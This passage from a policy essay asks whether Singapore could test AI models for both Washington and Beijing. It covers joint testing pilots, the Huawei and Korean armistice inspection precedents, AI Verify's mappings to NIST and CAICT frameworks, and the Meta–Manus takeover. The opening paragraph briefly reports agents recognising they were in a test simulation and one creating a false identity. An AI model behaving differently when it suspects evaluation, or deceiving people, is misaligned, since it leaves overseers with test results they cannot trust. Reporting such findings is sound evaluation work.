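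The calculations leave out two problems that appeared in the agent exercise: agents can recognise a test, and the test itself can be faulty. In English alone, agents seemed to realise at least seven times that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and then advised using such simulations responsibly. In the hacking tests, the instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. An automated search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Such faults can make a model look safer than it is, and rivals could mistake them for sabotage.

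The exercises were also easier than a test between rivals would be. The models were already available, the governments had little at stake in the scores, and the pilot teams met every week to resolve differences. China is not a member of the network, and the UK government coordinates it, so Beijing might not regard its methods as neutral. Washington and Beijing would also need agreed methods for testing agents, trying to break a model's safeguards, and studying how much a model helps a person carry out a task, none of which the network's 2026 guidance covers.

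### The British centre that inspected Huawei

Britain once tried inspecting a Chinese company's equipment instead of trusting the company. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the equipment it sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff held British security clearances and could read Huawei's source code. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, oversaw the work. Outside auditors checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

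The centre is strong evidence that Beijing will sometimes let foreigners inspect important Chinese technology. Huawei showed its code to people supervised by a close American ally's intelligence agency to keep its British customers, and Beijing didn't stop it. A Chinese AI company might do the same for a large enough market, although Singapore's market is small and Beijing guards its technology more closely now than it did in 2010.

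The inspectors had the same problem that AI testers would have with model versions. For years they couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the equipment, because Huawei's process for building software from that code wasn't consistent enough. In March 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. It criticised Huawei's engineering, but British officials said they did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The process was therefore fair enough for officials to reject the most serious suspicion about Huawei, but it still left Britain unsure about the equipment.

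American policy affected Huawei's fate in Britain more than the inspections did. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Two months later Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told phone companies to remove what they had by 2027. The British government argued that it could no longer be confident in Huawei's equipment if it had to use other chips. A Chinese AI laboratory could likewise cooperate with testers for ten years and then lose its market because of an American decision, so it would have less reason to agree to testing.

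### The Korean armistice commission

China once accepted an inspection body in which its enemies had chosen half the members. The Korean armistice of July 1953 created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The American-led United Nations Command named Sweden and Switzerland as members, and North Korea and China named Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice counted a country as neutral if it had sent no combat troops to Korea, so China's communist allies qualified.

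The commission had to check that neither side was bringing in extra troops or new kinds of weapons. Its teams worked at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. It had two members from each side and nobody to break a tie. The Swiss and Swedes complained that the Poles and Czechoslovaks obstructed inspections in the North, and the UN Command suspected those two delegations of spying in the South.

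In June 1956 the UN Command ended the inspections in the South, and the inspection teams in both halves of Korea withdrew to the demilitarised zone. A year later the Command renounced the limit on new weapons, and by early 1958 American nuclear weapons had arrived in South Korea. North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995. Swiss and Swedish officers are still stationed at the border.

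Letting each side name members of the inspection commission was enough to get Chinese and American commanders to sign the Korean armistice, but it did not make the inspections work. Shared logs and commitments could settle some factual disputes of the kind the inspectors in Korea could not resolve, though they would not help if a laboratory refused to let the testers in.

### Singapore, a panel or a new institution

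Singapore could start testing sooner than any new body, since it already has tools, engineers and experience with joint exercises. But it would be a single target for spies and political pressure, and a government that disliked a verdict could blame Singapore for it.

A panel would spread the responsibility, perhaps among two engineers named by Beijing, two named by Washington and a Singaporean chair whom both accepted. Beijing could not then complain that others had picked the judges, as it did about the South China Sea arbitrators. But if the engineers voted with the governments that named them, the chair would decide every disputed case, and both governments would again have to trust Singapore. The chair would have less power if the panel voted only on questions that re-running a test couldn't settle, such as whether an answer gave real help with a weapon.

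On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", a broad treaty that would set out principles and ways to cooperate. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also said AI might need a new international institution. His examples were the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also sends inspectors to nuclear sites. He mentioned them as bodies that set common standards, so it is unclear whether he wanted an AI inspectorate as well. He did call for rigorous testing before developers deploy their systems.

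Beijing would probably accept a UN body more readily than a laboratory in Singapore, because China would have a say in the rules and in choosing the inspectors. Washington is the larger obstacle. According to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), Trump told the same assembly four days before Balakrishnan spoke that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A new treaty would also take years to negotiate.

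Singapore's ministers have also suggested smaller steps. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum on China that countries could regulate AI differently and still measure the same things (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, has compared the safeguards that AI may need to those of civil aviation. Countries generally recognise one another's aviation safety certificates but can still ground an aircraft, as China did with Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, two days before the United States. Beijing could similarly rely on Singapore's test results in ordinary cases without being bound by them.

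AI testing could use several laboratories, as chemical weapons inspections do. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two approved laboratories to analyse any sample sent off-site. China, the United States and Singapore have all had laboratories on the approved list, and Singapore's belongs to its defence research organisation. To stay on the list, laboratories must keep passing tests in which they identify chemicals in prepared samples. An AI body could similarly give each laboratory a model with a hidden ability, known only to the body, and check whether the laboratory finds it. That would replace trust in a laboratory's competence with a record of its results. It would do less to protect secrets, so tests that needed the model's weights would still have to take place in the developer's country.

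## What the mappings to American and Chinese frameworks show

Singapore's written framework, AI Verify, is the only part of its testing programme that both American and Chinese institutions have worked on. IMDA has twice mapped it to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and announced after the first exercise that the two frameworks "are aligned". In November 2026 IMDA completed a similar exercise with CAICT. These mappings do less than the announcements suggest. They give only weak support to a Chinese official who concludes from the NIST mappings that AI Verify is an American framework with a Singaporean name, or to an optimist who concludes from the CAICT one that China now accepts Singapore as a tester.

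### One row of the 2023 mapping

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) in January 2023. It is voluntary advice for organisations that build or use AI, divided into 19 categories under four headings: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (work out what a system is for and whom it could harm), Measure (assess the risks) and Manage (act on them). The mapping that NIST (2023) issued with IMDA that October is a table listing the 19 categories beside the corresponding AI Verify items.

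The first category, GOVERN 1, covers whether an organisation has clear and effective policies for dealing with AI risks. The mapping lists 17 AI Verify entries beside it, including Transparency 1.1.1, Safety 4.1.1 and 4.3.1, and Fairness 7.2, 7.7 and 7.8. A three-part number refers to a single check and a two-part number to every check in that section, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*.

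Most of the checks are about paperwork. In an example from the current version of the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a company writes an in-house policy on what it will tell consumers about its AI system, and the policy document is the evidence. That version has 106 such checks, of which 17 concern safety and 14 concern security.

Suppose a Singaporean company has finished AI Verify's checks on a loan-scoring system and wants to sell it to an American bank. The bank follows NIST's framework and asks how the company meets GOVERN 1. The company finds that row in the mapping and sends the bank the documents it already prepared for the 17 entries listed there. Reusing them could save the company weeks of writing.

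The documents are only a partial answer, though. AI Verify deals with one system at a time, while GOVERN 1 covers policies across the whole organisation, so the file on the loan scorer contains little about the company's other products. The bank also has to decide for itself whether the evidence is good enough, because NIST doesn't certify companies against its framework and AI Verify has no pass mark.

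NIST and IMDA also left AI Verify's technical tests out of the mapping because, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, NIST's framework has no testing software to match them with. A company can still use the tests to follow NIST's advice, for example by running AI Verify's fairness measurements to see whether a system works equally well for different groups. But the mapping compares management practices. Two governments arguing about a dangerous model would want to know how hard the testers had tried to make it misbehave and what score they counted as dangerous, and none of the 19 rows covers either question.

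### The 2025 mapping

IMDA released a second mapping when it extended AI Verify to generative AI in May 2025. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) covers NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 supplement that suggests specific actions for systems that produce text, images and other content. This mapping is much more detailed than the first, and pairs each of 212 suggested actions with at least one AI Verify item.

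Even at this level of detail, matched items can differ greatly. In one action, NIST advises developers to make a test plan before they build highly capable models, and to check periodically whether the models could help someone with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. IMDA matched this action with a single item, Safety 4.4.1, which it also matched with seven other actions. Since companies answer AI Verify's process checks with documents, a company could complete the paperwork for that item before testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

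Both mappings came out of Singapore's official relationship with Washington. IMDA and NIST made the first under the Singapore–US Partnership for Growth and Innovation, an economic programme. IMDA said its aims were to reduce companies' costs of meeting several sets of requirements and to signal the two countries' common goal of encouraging innovation while limiting its risks. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation said the second mapping "reaffirms the alignment between our two countries' AI governance frameworks".

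By then American policy had changed. NIST had written the generative AI profile under an executive order of President Joe Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. In July Trump's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. One row of the 2023 mapping, GOVERN 3, covers diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce, and NIST and IMDA listed 11 AI Verify entries beside it. If NIST deletes the category, Singapore can keep its own items. "Aligned" describes how two documents compared when they were mapped, and Singapore has not promised to follow later changes in American policy.

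### The mapping with CAICT

According to an IMDA factsheet that Yew cites, IMDA and CAICT have mapped "their respective AI governance frameworks", which could save businesses that operate in both countries from doing the same compliance work twice. Lim reports that Singapore's digital ministry said the purpose of the mapping was to support safe and responsible use of AI.

Neither account names the frameworks that the two institutions compared. Singapore's was presumably AI Verify, since Yew then says that AI Verify has "also" been mapped to NIST's framework. China's could have been any of several. If it was CAICT's own evaluation criteria, a company could reuse its AI Verify documents to get a CAICT score to show customers. If it was the national standard used in registering public chatbots, the mapping would compare AI Verify with the rules that the CAC enforces. A mapping to China's voluntary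 AI safety framework would be the most relevant to a deal between Washington and Beijing, because that framework discusses biological weapons and loss of human control.

| | October 2023 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's partner | NIST | NIST | CAICT |
| What is on the other side | AI Risk Management Framework | Generative AI profile | A Chinese AI governance framework, not named in the press accounts |
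| Level of detail | 19 categories | 212 suggested actions | Not given in the press accounts |
| Stated purpose | Lower costs for companies that face several sets of requirements | Make it easier to meet AI safety obligations in both countries | Avoid duplicate compliance work and support safe use of AI |

Anyone can read the two NIST mappings row by row. The accounts of the Chinese mapping don't reproduce any of its rows, so readers can't tell from them whether CAICT and IMDA compared technical tests as well as paperwork, or how closely the items match.

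Any rows on political content would be especially revealing, because AI Verify has no counterpart to the Chinese requirement that a chatbot refuse to damage the country's image. An accurate mapping to the registration standard would have to leave that row blank or mark it as a difference. If the two institutions matched the requirement with a general item on safety or accountability, the mapping would look more complete than it was, and a company that relied on it could unexpectedly fall short when it applied to register.

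Singapore has described the Chinese mapping more cautiously than the American ones. It presented the NIST mappings as signs of shared goals as well as a convenience for business, but the reported reasons for the CAICT mapping are all practical. Singapore may have avoided the word "aligned" because it didn't want to upset Washington, or because its rules differ more from China's than from America's.

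Three official Chinese accounts of that week's meetings don't mention the mapping at all: the CAC's notice, Yicai's summary of the Digital Policy Dialogue and Xinhua's report on the Joint Council. They are short, and CAICT answers to the industry ministry rather than to the CAC or the National Data Administration, so other officials may have described it elsewhere. Still, Singapore's digital and foreign ministries both publicised the mapping, while the Chinese bodies that met Singapore that week did not.

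The exercise follows an earlier one on data. In September 2025, Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, told the Digital Policy Dialogue about a guide that compares ASEAN's and China's contract clauses for sending personal data abroad. He called it the first mapping of China's frameworks with those of other jurisdictions (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How*). He also proposed widening the dialogue's work on AI safety into "digital exchange", which could include pilot projects in Chinese cities and industrial uses of AI.

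China had also shown some interest in AI Verify. In December 2025 Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said that China saw Singapore's work with companies on AI Verify as an "interesting experience" and wanted to understand it better, according to the transcript in Gan (2025), *DPM Gan Kim Yong at the Q&A Segment for the Media Wrap-up*. This is a Singaporean minister's account of Chinese views, but the mapping 11 months later supports it.

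### Is AI Verify an American framework?

AI Verify's release date is evidence that Singapore did not copy NIST. Singapore released it in May 2022, eight months before NIST finished the AI RMF, when NIST was still running public working groups on its framework. Singapore could have drawn on NIST's early drafts, and American technology companies advised Singapore on the design. But both documents already existed when the two agencies compared them in 2023.

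There is one sign that Singapore adjusted its framework to fit NIST's. AI Verify has eleven principles, but the 2023 mapping includes six items under a twelfth heading, "Organisational Considerations", each paired with a different NIST category. IMDA probably added them because the comparison had exposed gaps. The heading is missing from the 2025 mapping and the current framework. Even if NIST's framework prompted the additions, a few more questions about how a company organises itself would hardly favour American models over Chinese ones.

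*Crosswalk Documents* also lists mappings between NIST's AI framework and Japanese and Korean guidance, international standards, the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Union's proposed AI Act. Being mapped to NIST's framework has not led people to regard the AI Act as an American instrument. Microsoft and a software industry association supplied some of the mappings. Anyone can submit one if the other document is free to use and the mapping describes NIST's framework accurately and isn't an advertisement. NIST warns that a listing does not mean it endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other.

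AI Verify's links to international standards support the same conclusion. IMDA has mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies can hire an auditor to certify that they meet this standard, which they can't do with NIST's framework. In a comment on the AI Verify Foundation's site, Wael William Diab, who chairs the committee behind the standard, said the mapping showed Singapore's "strong support in advancing global harmonisation".

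China votes on that committee and issued a national version of the standard in 2024, so Chinese companies and AI Verify already share a reference point. The United States has some influence over the committee because the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. But Chinese experts can propose and amend texts there, which they can't do at NIST.

The best evidence of how Beijing views the American mappings is that CAICT, a state institute, mapped its own framework to Singapore's after Singapore had twice announced its alignment with the United States. Chinese officials would have had little reason to allow this if they thought the American mappings had made AI Verify an American instrument. They may still suspect that Singapore's testers have picked up American habits, but any evidence of that would be in the joint work on test methods, where engineers decide how to question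 a model and grade its answers.

### Where Chinese and Singaporean rules differ

CAICT had studied Singapore's rules, or at least contributed to a comparison with them, before it began to publicise any mapping. It supplied the China team for a United Nations University study by Chin and colleagues, published in October 2025, which compares China, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom on self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows. Chin and colleagues warn that governments can adopt the same words, such as "privacy" and "security", and still interpret them differently. This warning applies directly to mappings.

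China and Singapore differ most in the legal force of their AI rules. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) describes several sets of Chinese regulations, overseen by the CAC, on lawful data, content labelling and the protection of minors. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules.

Labelling is a good example. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files. AI Verify's transparency checks include a company's internal policy on what to tell consumers. A mapping could reasonably put these in the same row, because both are about people knowing when they are dealing with AI. But a company with an excellent policy would still break Chinese law if it left out the labels, and one that labels everything correctly may not have a policy to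 show a Singaporean assessor.

The rules on sending data abroad, one of the three fields in the UN University study, differ in a similar way. A company in Singapore that sends customer records to Shanghai must ensure that the recipient protects them to a comparable standard. It can use ASEAN's model clauses for this, but it doesn't have to. A company in China that sends ordinary personal data on 200,000 people to Singapore in a year must generally either sign the CAC's standard contract and file it with a provincial office, or obtain a certification. Above a million people, it needs a security assessment by the CAC. The guide that Tan described shows the Chinese company's lawyers which ASEAN clause resembles which Chinese one, but they can't file the ASEAN contract in place of the Chinese contract.

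Chin and colleagues suggest a use for documents like AI Verify's that gets around some of these differences. A developer would disclose how it designed, built and deployed a system, and institutions in other countries would judge the disclosure by their own principles. A Chinese buyer could read an AI Verify report this way, using the mapping to see what each part corresponds to, and still reach a different verdict from a buyer in Singapore. The study also recommends "ethical self-certification reports", which sound much like what AI Verify already produces. Such disclosures would help companies trade, but governments that suspect each other's laboratories of hiding things would put little trust in a developer's account of its own model.

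### What the mapping commits China to

The CAICT mapping belongs on the lowest of the five degrees of acceptance because it doesn't recognise any test result, give anyone access to a model or bind either government. Suppose a Singaporean company with an AI Verify report wants to offer a tutoring chatbot to the public in Shanghai. The mapping shows which documents the company can reuse, but it must still go through the CAC's full registration, and the mapping won't help if the chatbot gives an answer about Tibet that the CAC considers wrong.

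CAICT can't promise more than that, because the CAC decides which services can register, and the security authorities would have a say over access to an unreleased model. Premier Li Qiang's welcome suggests that the mapping had approval from the top of the government, but he could welcome a comparison of documents without conceding anything.

The mapping is therefore good evidence that Beijing doesn't object to AI Verify, but it does little to show that Beijing would let Singapore test a Chinese model. Singapore is in a similar position with the United States, since the NIST mappings don't oblige any American agency to accept a Singaporean result either.

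Standards for the tests themselves would bring Singapore closer to the role of examiner. In April 2026, it hosted a meeting of more than 250 AI standards experts from over 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China. Singapore had proposed a new standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking generative AI and on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the aim is to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. The 2023 mapping did not cover this subject.

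If experts from both countries approved such a standard, Singapore could test models by a method that neither government could easily dismiss as the other's. China could also adopt the method and do the testing itself. Chin and colleagues point out that governments can make a voluntary standard compulsory by law, so the CAC could one day require Chinese laboratories to follow a testing standard that Singapore had proposed, with CAICT running the tests.

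## Whether Chinese firms and researchers in Singapore build trust or suspicion

Many of the Chinese companies whose models Singapore might test already do business there. Two of China's largest technology groups belong to the foundation that manages AI Verify, and Singapore's national language model now comes in a version based on a Chinese one. These ties could make Beijing more comfortable with Singaporean testers, but they could also make it nervous. Some Chinese companies moved to Singapore to distance themselves from the Chinese government, and one of them, Manus, then sold itself to Meta.

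### Chinese companies in Singapore

China's outbound direct investment reached $174 billion in 2025, and Singapore received more of it than any other country in Asia, law minister Edwin Tong said at the launch of SIAC's Beijing office. That total covers every industry, and AI may be a small part of it. But the big Chinese internet companies all operate in Singapore. TikTok has one of its two headquarters there, Alibaba's cloud business runs its international operations from the city, and Tencent and Huawei have data centres there for cloud customers. The model developers Zhipu and MiniMax both have Singapore-based companies in their corporate groups, according to *Manus to Meta* in the newsletter taocomms.

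Singapore's government encourages Chinese companies to operate there. Sim (2026), a senior minister of state, told a business audience in March that Chinese companies could use Singapore as a base for reaching Southeast Asian markets.

Chinese companies in Singapore could make Beijing more willing to accept Singapore's tests. A Chinese cloud company that sells to Singapore's banks would gain from a local test report and might ask Beijing to allow the testing. Its staff would also hear how testers treated other Chinese companies, so they could warn Beijing about a biased test.

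But companies may like Singapore for reasons that make Chinese officials uneasy. Forster and Kua, in *How China Block of AI Deal Could Stop ‘Singapore-Washing’*, describe Chinese AI start-ups that base themselves there or elsewhere to distance themselves "legally and politically from Beijing". A start-up that moves to Singapore for that reason trusts the country, but its move doesn't increase Beijing's trust.

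Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, are general members of the AI Verify Foundation. In its membership statement, Alibaba Cloud says it wants to help advance AI testing tools and share standards. Ant writes more generally about the need for agreed principles and ways to find gaps in AI governance. Neither company offers to open a model to inspection. American companies had more say in the foundation from its launch in June 2023, when the premier members, which set its strategic direction, included Google, IBM and Microsoft but no Chinese company.

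Like the CAICT mapping, their membership suggests that Beijing does not object to AI Verify. Chinese regulators stopped Ant's stock market listing in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, so Ant has good reason to avoid foreign commitments that might annoy the regulators.

### SEA-LION's Chinese foundation

AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. Several earlier versions were based on American models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 the programme released a version based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. AI Singapore's engineers, with technical help from Alibaba, further trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on text in languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Tamil. They still offer a Gemma version.

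Singapore has a practical reason to use models from both countries. After Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information said the country would "diversify and maintain access to a range of AI models" from several providers.

Singapore trusts Alibaba's Qwen enough to build its SEA-LION model on it. Alibaba had already published Qwen's weights for anyone to download, so this isn't evidence that Beijing trusts Singapore.

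SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's ranking of how well models handle the region's languages, is slightly better evidence. Alibaba advertised that the new SEA-LION model came first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. So a large Chinese company was happy to quote a Singaporean score to customers, and nobody in Beijing is known to have objected. But the score was flattering and measured language skill, and a finding that Alibaba's Qwen could help someone make a nerve agent would get a different reception.

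### What Chinese scientists agreed to

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference of AI safety researchers from 11 countries. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, helped plan it alongside Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended, as did staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published on 8 May.

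*Singapore Continues Efforts to Align International AI Governance Frameworks*, by the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia, summarises the three areas of research in the Consensus: risk assessment, which includes testing; building systems that do what their designers specify; and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. For risk assessment, the researchers want precise, repeatable measurements of AI systems. They also want work on what outside auditors would need, including secure facilities where auditors could examine a system closely without exposing the developer's intellectual property. A Chinese laboratory would need much the same protection before it gave Singaporeans access to an unreleased model.

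Chinese scientists have publicly agreed that outside audits of AI are worth developing, but not that Singapore should carry them out or that China should accept the results. The Consensus lists research problems and binds no government. Xue chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, so his views probably reach officials, but he can't make promises for the CAC or the security ministry. Tsinghua is a state university, so Beijing probably at least tolerated the visit.

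Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed offers to fund research projects that the Consensus had prioritised. She thanked the UN Development Programme for coming and mentioned a meeting that morning with Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist who campaigns on AI safety, but she named no Chinese participant. She also said that Singapore would seek out "like-minded countries". She seems to have meant other small countries, because she next said that small countries could influence international norms together, though Western governments often use the phrase for one another.

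Meetings like these let Chinese researchers judge whether Singapore's testers are competent and argue fairly, but they show much less about whether a laboratory in Singapore could keep secrets.

### How Manus was sold and bought back

Manus is an AI agent that can do market research or write an app with little supervision. Its founder, Xiao Hong, is Chinese, and engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, built the early version. The group also set up a Singapore company around 2023. A Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal publisher Chambers traces this history from company records and press reports.

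Manus launched in March 2025 and grew quickly. That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, which drew US regulators' attention, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus案为“新加坡洗白”敲警钟* (2026). In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. It laid off most of its staff in China and relocated about 40 core engineers, according to Yicai Global's *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*. It also dropped a planned partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025).

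On 29 December 2025, Manus, which had 105 employees, announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the purchase price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Fortune (2025), Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it would assess the deal. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that two Manus executives had been advised not to leave China for the time being. The ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of this. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to cancel it. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, as ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* noted. Meta had already taken control. When Lianhe Zaobao checked Singapore's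 company register the next day, Meta's people had replaced the directors of the Singapore company, and Xiao was no longer on the board.

Meta began separating the two businesses in June by barring Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August some of Manus's former investors bought it back for $2 billion. Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not take part. The Chinese internet company Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder, according to a person close to Manus cited in Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026).

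On 11 August, Manus told customers in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would soon be independent again. It said it would delete data that some users had generated since Meta's purchase, to comply with regulators in certain jurisdictions. Those users could back up their files first and restore them two days later. On 1 September, Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations under its founding team.

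### The legal grounds

The NDRC acted under China's rules for reviewing foreign investment on national security grounds, even though the buyer was American and the company it bought was Singaporean. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment that a foreigner makes in China "directly or indirectly", and the review rules apply when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in fields such as key technologies. If reviewers find a threat to national security, they must prohibit the deal, and the law allows no appeal. If the deal has already gone through, the parties must undo it.

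The published decision gives no reasons, so the NDRC's thinking has to be inferred. The lawyer writing for Chambers infers it from the decision's wording, which refers to the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and not to shares in a Singapore company. On this reading, the NDRC saw the product, technology and team as a single project that had begun in China, and moving the headquarters didn't change that. The lawyer adds that it is hard to know in advance how strong a connection with China is enough for the NDRC to intervene.

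The commerce ministry had mentioned other laws in January, including those on technology exports, outbound investment and cross-border data transfers. No Chinese authority has announced that the deal broke any of them. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that the ban is probably the first publicly reported one in China's AI sector since the review rules took effect in 2021.

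### Singapore's response

Singapore did not try to stop the sale or defend it after China banned it. In February, Deputy Prime Minister Gan (2026) told parliament in *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* that Singapore's competition regulator was not reviewing the deal. The companies had not notified the regulator, since notification is voluntary in Singapore, and the regulator had seen no sign of harm to competition. He described acquisitions as a common way for start-ups and their investors to cash out.

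The government made no public comment for more than two months after the ban. On 6 July, national development minister Chee Hong Tat said that China's intervention had not violated Singapore's laws and that Singapore respected the national security considerations of both China and the United States, according to Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026). He was speaking at a forum on relations with China. In the same speech, he said Singapore and China could deepen their cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore, China can deepen cooperation on green transition, AI, aging* (2026).

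A member of parliament then asked at what point foreign laws that reach Singapore companies infringe the country's sovereignty. In *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach*, Gan (2026) answered on 4 August that a state may make laws about conduct abroad but may not enforce them in Singapore without Singapore's consent. His reply, which did not name Manus, added that Singapore helps foreign authorities with investigations where its own laws allow.

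Beijing could find it reassuring that Singapore neither encouraged Meta to resist the ban nor turned it into a quarrel about sovereignty. American officials may find the same conduct less reassuring.

Gan's rule would also apply to a testing centre. If a Chinese laboratory delivered its weights to Singapore and Beijing then decided that the test had gone too far, Chinese officials couldn't seize the machines themselves. They would have to rely on Singapore's government or courts to return them, and neither could undo any copying that had already happened. In the Manus case, Beijing got its way without enforcing anything in Singapore. It could put pressure on founders with ties to China, and Meta, which earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, had its own reasons to comply. Beijing would have much less leverage over a Singaporean testing agency.

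### Distrust of Singapore or control of technology

Most of the evidence suggests that Beijing was guarding technology and had no particular complaint about Singapore. The deal had drawn criticism for leaking technology to the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026). The NDRC prohibited a foreign takeover, but it didn't publicly order Manus to return to China. In June the company was considering restructuring as a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Its August note to users doesn't mention such a change and says it stores its data in the United States and Singapore. If Beijing had thought Singapore itself was unsafe, it would have had good reason to insist on moving that data to China.

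Diplomatic relations did not suffer either. Four weeks after the ban, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told his Singaporean counterpart that the countries' partnership had "maintained strong momentum", according to *Wang Yi Holds Talks with Singaporean Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The mapping with CAICT followed in November. In 2016, by contrast, Chinese state media attacked Singapore by name after it annoyed Beijing over the South China Sea.

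Semafor reported the week after the ban that a growing number of analysts and executives thought Meta and Manus had simply mishandled the deal. Other Chinese founders don't seem to have concluded that Singapore is closed to them. In early May the AI start-up MiroMind stopped its services in China and moved some staff to Singapore to keep its operations separate, the South China Morning Post reported. A venture capitalist told Lianhe Zaobao that the affair might help Singapore by filtering out companies that came to avoid regulation.

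Beijing could distrust Singapore even without thinking it hostile. Singapore's laws gave it no obvious reason to ask where Manus's technology had come from, and its competition regulator saw nothing to review. A Chinese official could conclude that Singapore will not protect Chinese technology for China. The same official might notice that Lawrence Wong has publicly warned companies not to use Singapore to get around American export controls. The comparison is a little unfair, since China is not known to have asked Singapore to block the sale of Manus. But a tester can lose secrets because it doesn't care enough about protecting them, even if it isn't disloyal, so Beijing would want to know that Singapore took protecting Chinese secrets as seriously as it takes American controls on chips.

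The affair also shows that some of the optimism about Chinese openness was misplaced. After Meta announced the purchase, Fu Fangjian, a finance professor at Singapore Management University, said that China did not seem intent on stopping its AI companies from expanding abroad, and pointed out that DeepSeek and Qwen were open-source. He may still be right about expansion. Beijing let Manus move to Singapore and intervened only when an American company bought it. It also lets Alibaba give away Qwen's weights, which benefits American companies too. But it refused to allow the transfer of a whole team and its product to a single American owner.

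### What Manus implies for model weights

According to Yicai Global, Manus's agents relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude, an American model that isn't available in China. So the technology Beijing kept from Meta was largely the engineering around another company's model, along with the people who knew how to do it. If Beijing thought that was worth cancelling a $2 billion deal, it would have even more reason to protect the unpublished weights of a leading Chinese model.

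Meta would have owned Manus permanently, while a tester in Singapore would hold the weights for a few weeks and then delete them. That difference matters a lot if Beijing is worried about who controls China's AI industry, but much less if it is worried about copying, because anyone who copied the weights could keep using them after the test ended.

On either reading of the Manus affair, Beijing is unlikely to let a laboratory send unpublished weights to Singapore. Whether it would allow tests in China depends on which reading is right. If Beijing only wants to keep technology from leaving, it could let Singaporean engineers query a model inside China, or even examine its weights there. If it distrusts Singaporeans themselves, moving the test to China would not be enough. The evidence favours the first reading, but only moderately, because the case involved an American buyer and no Singaporean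 official ever asked to see anything secret.

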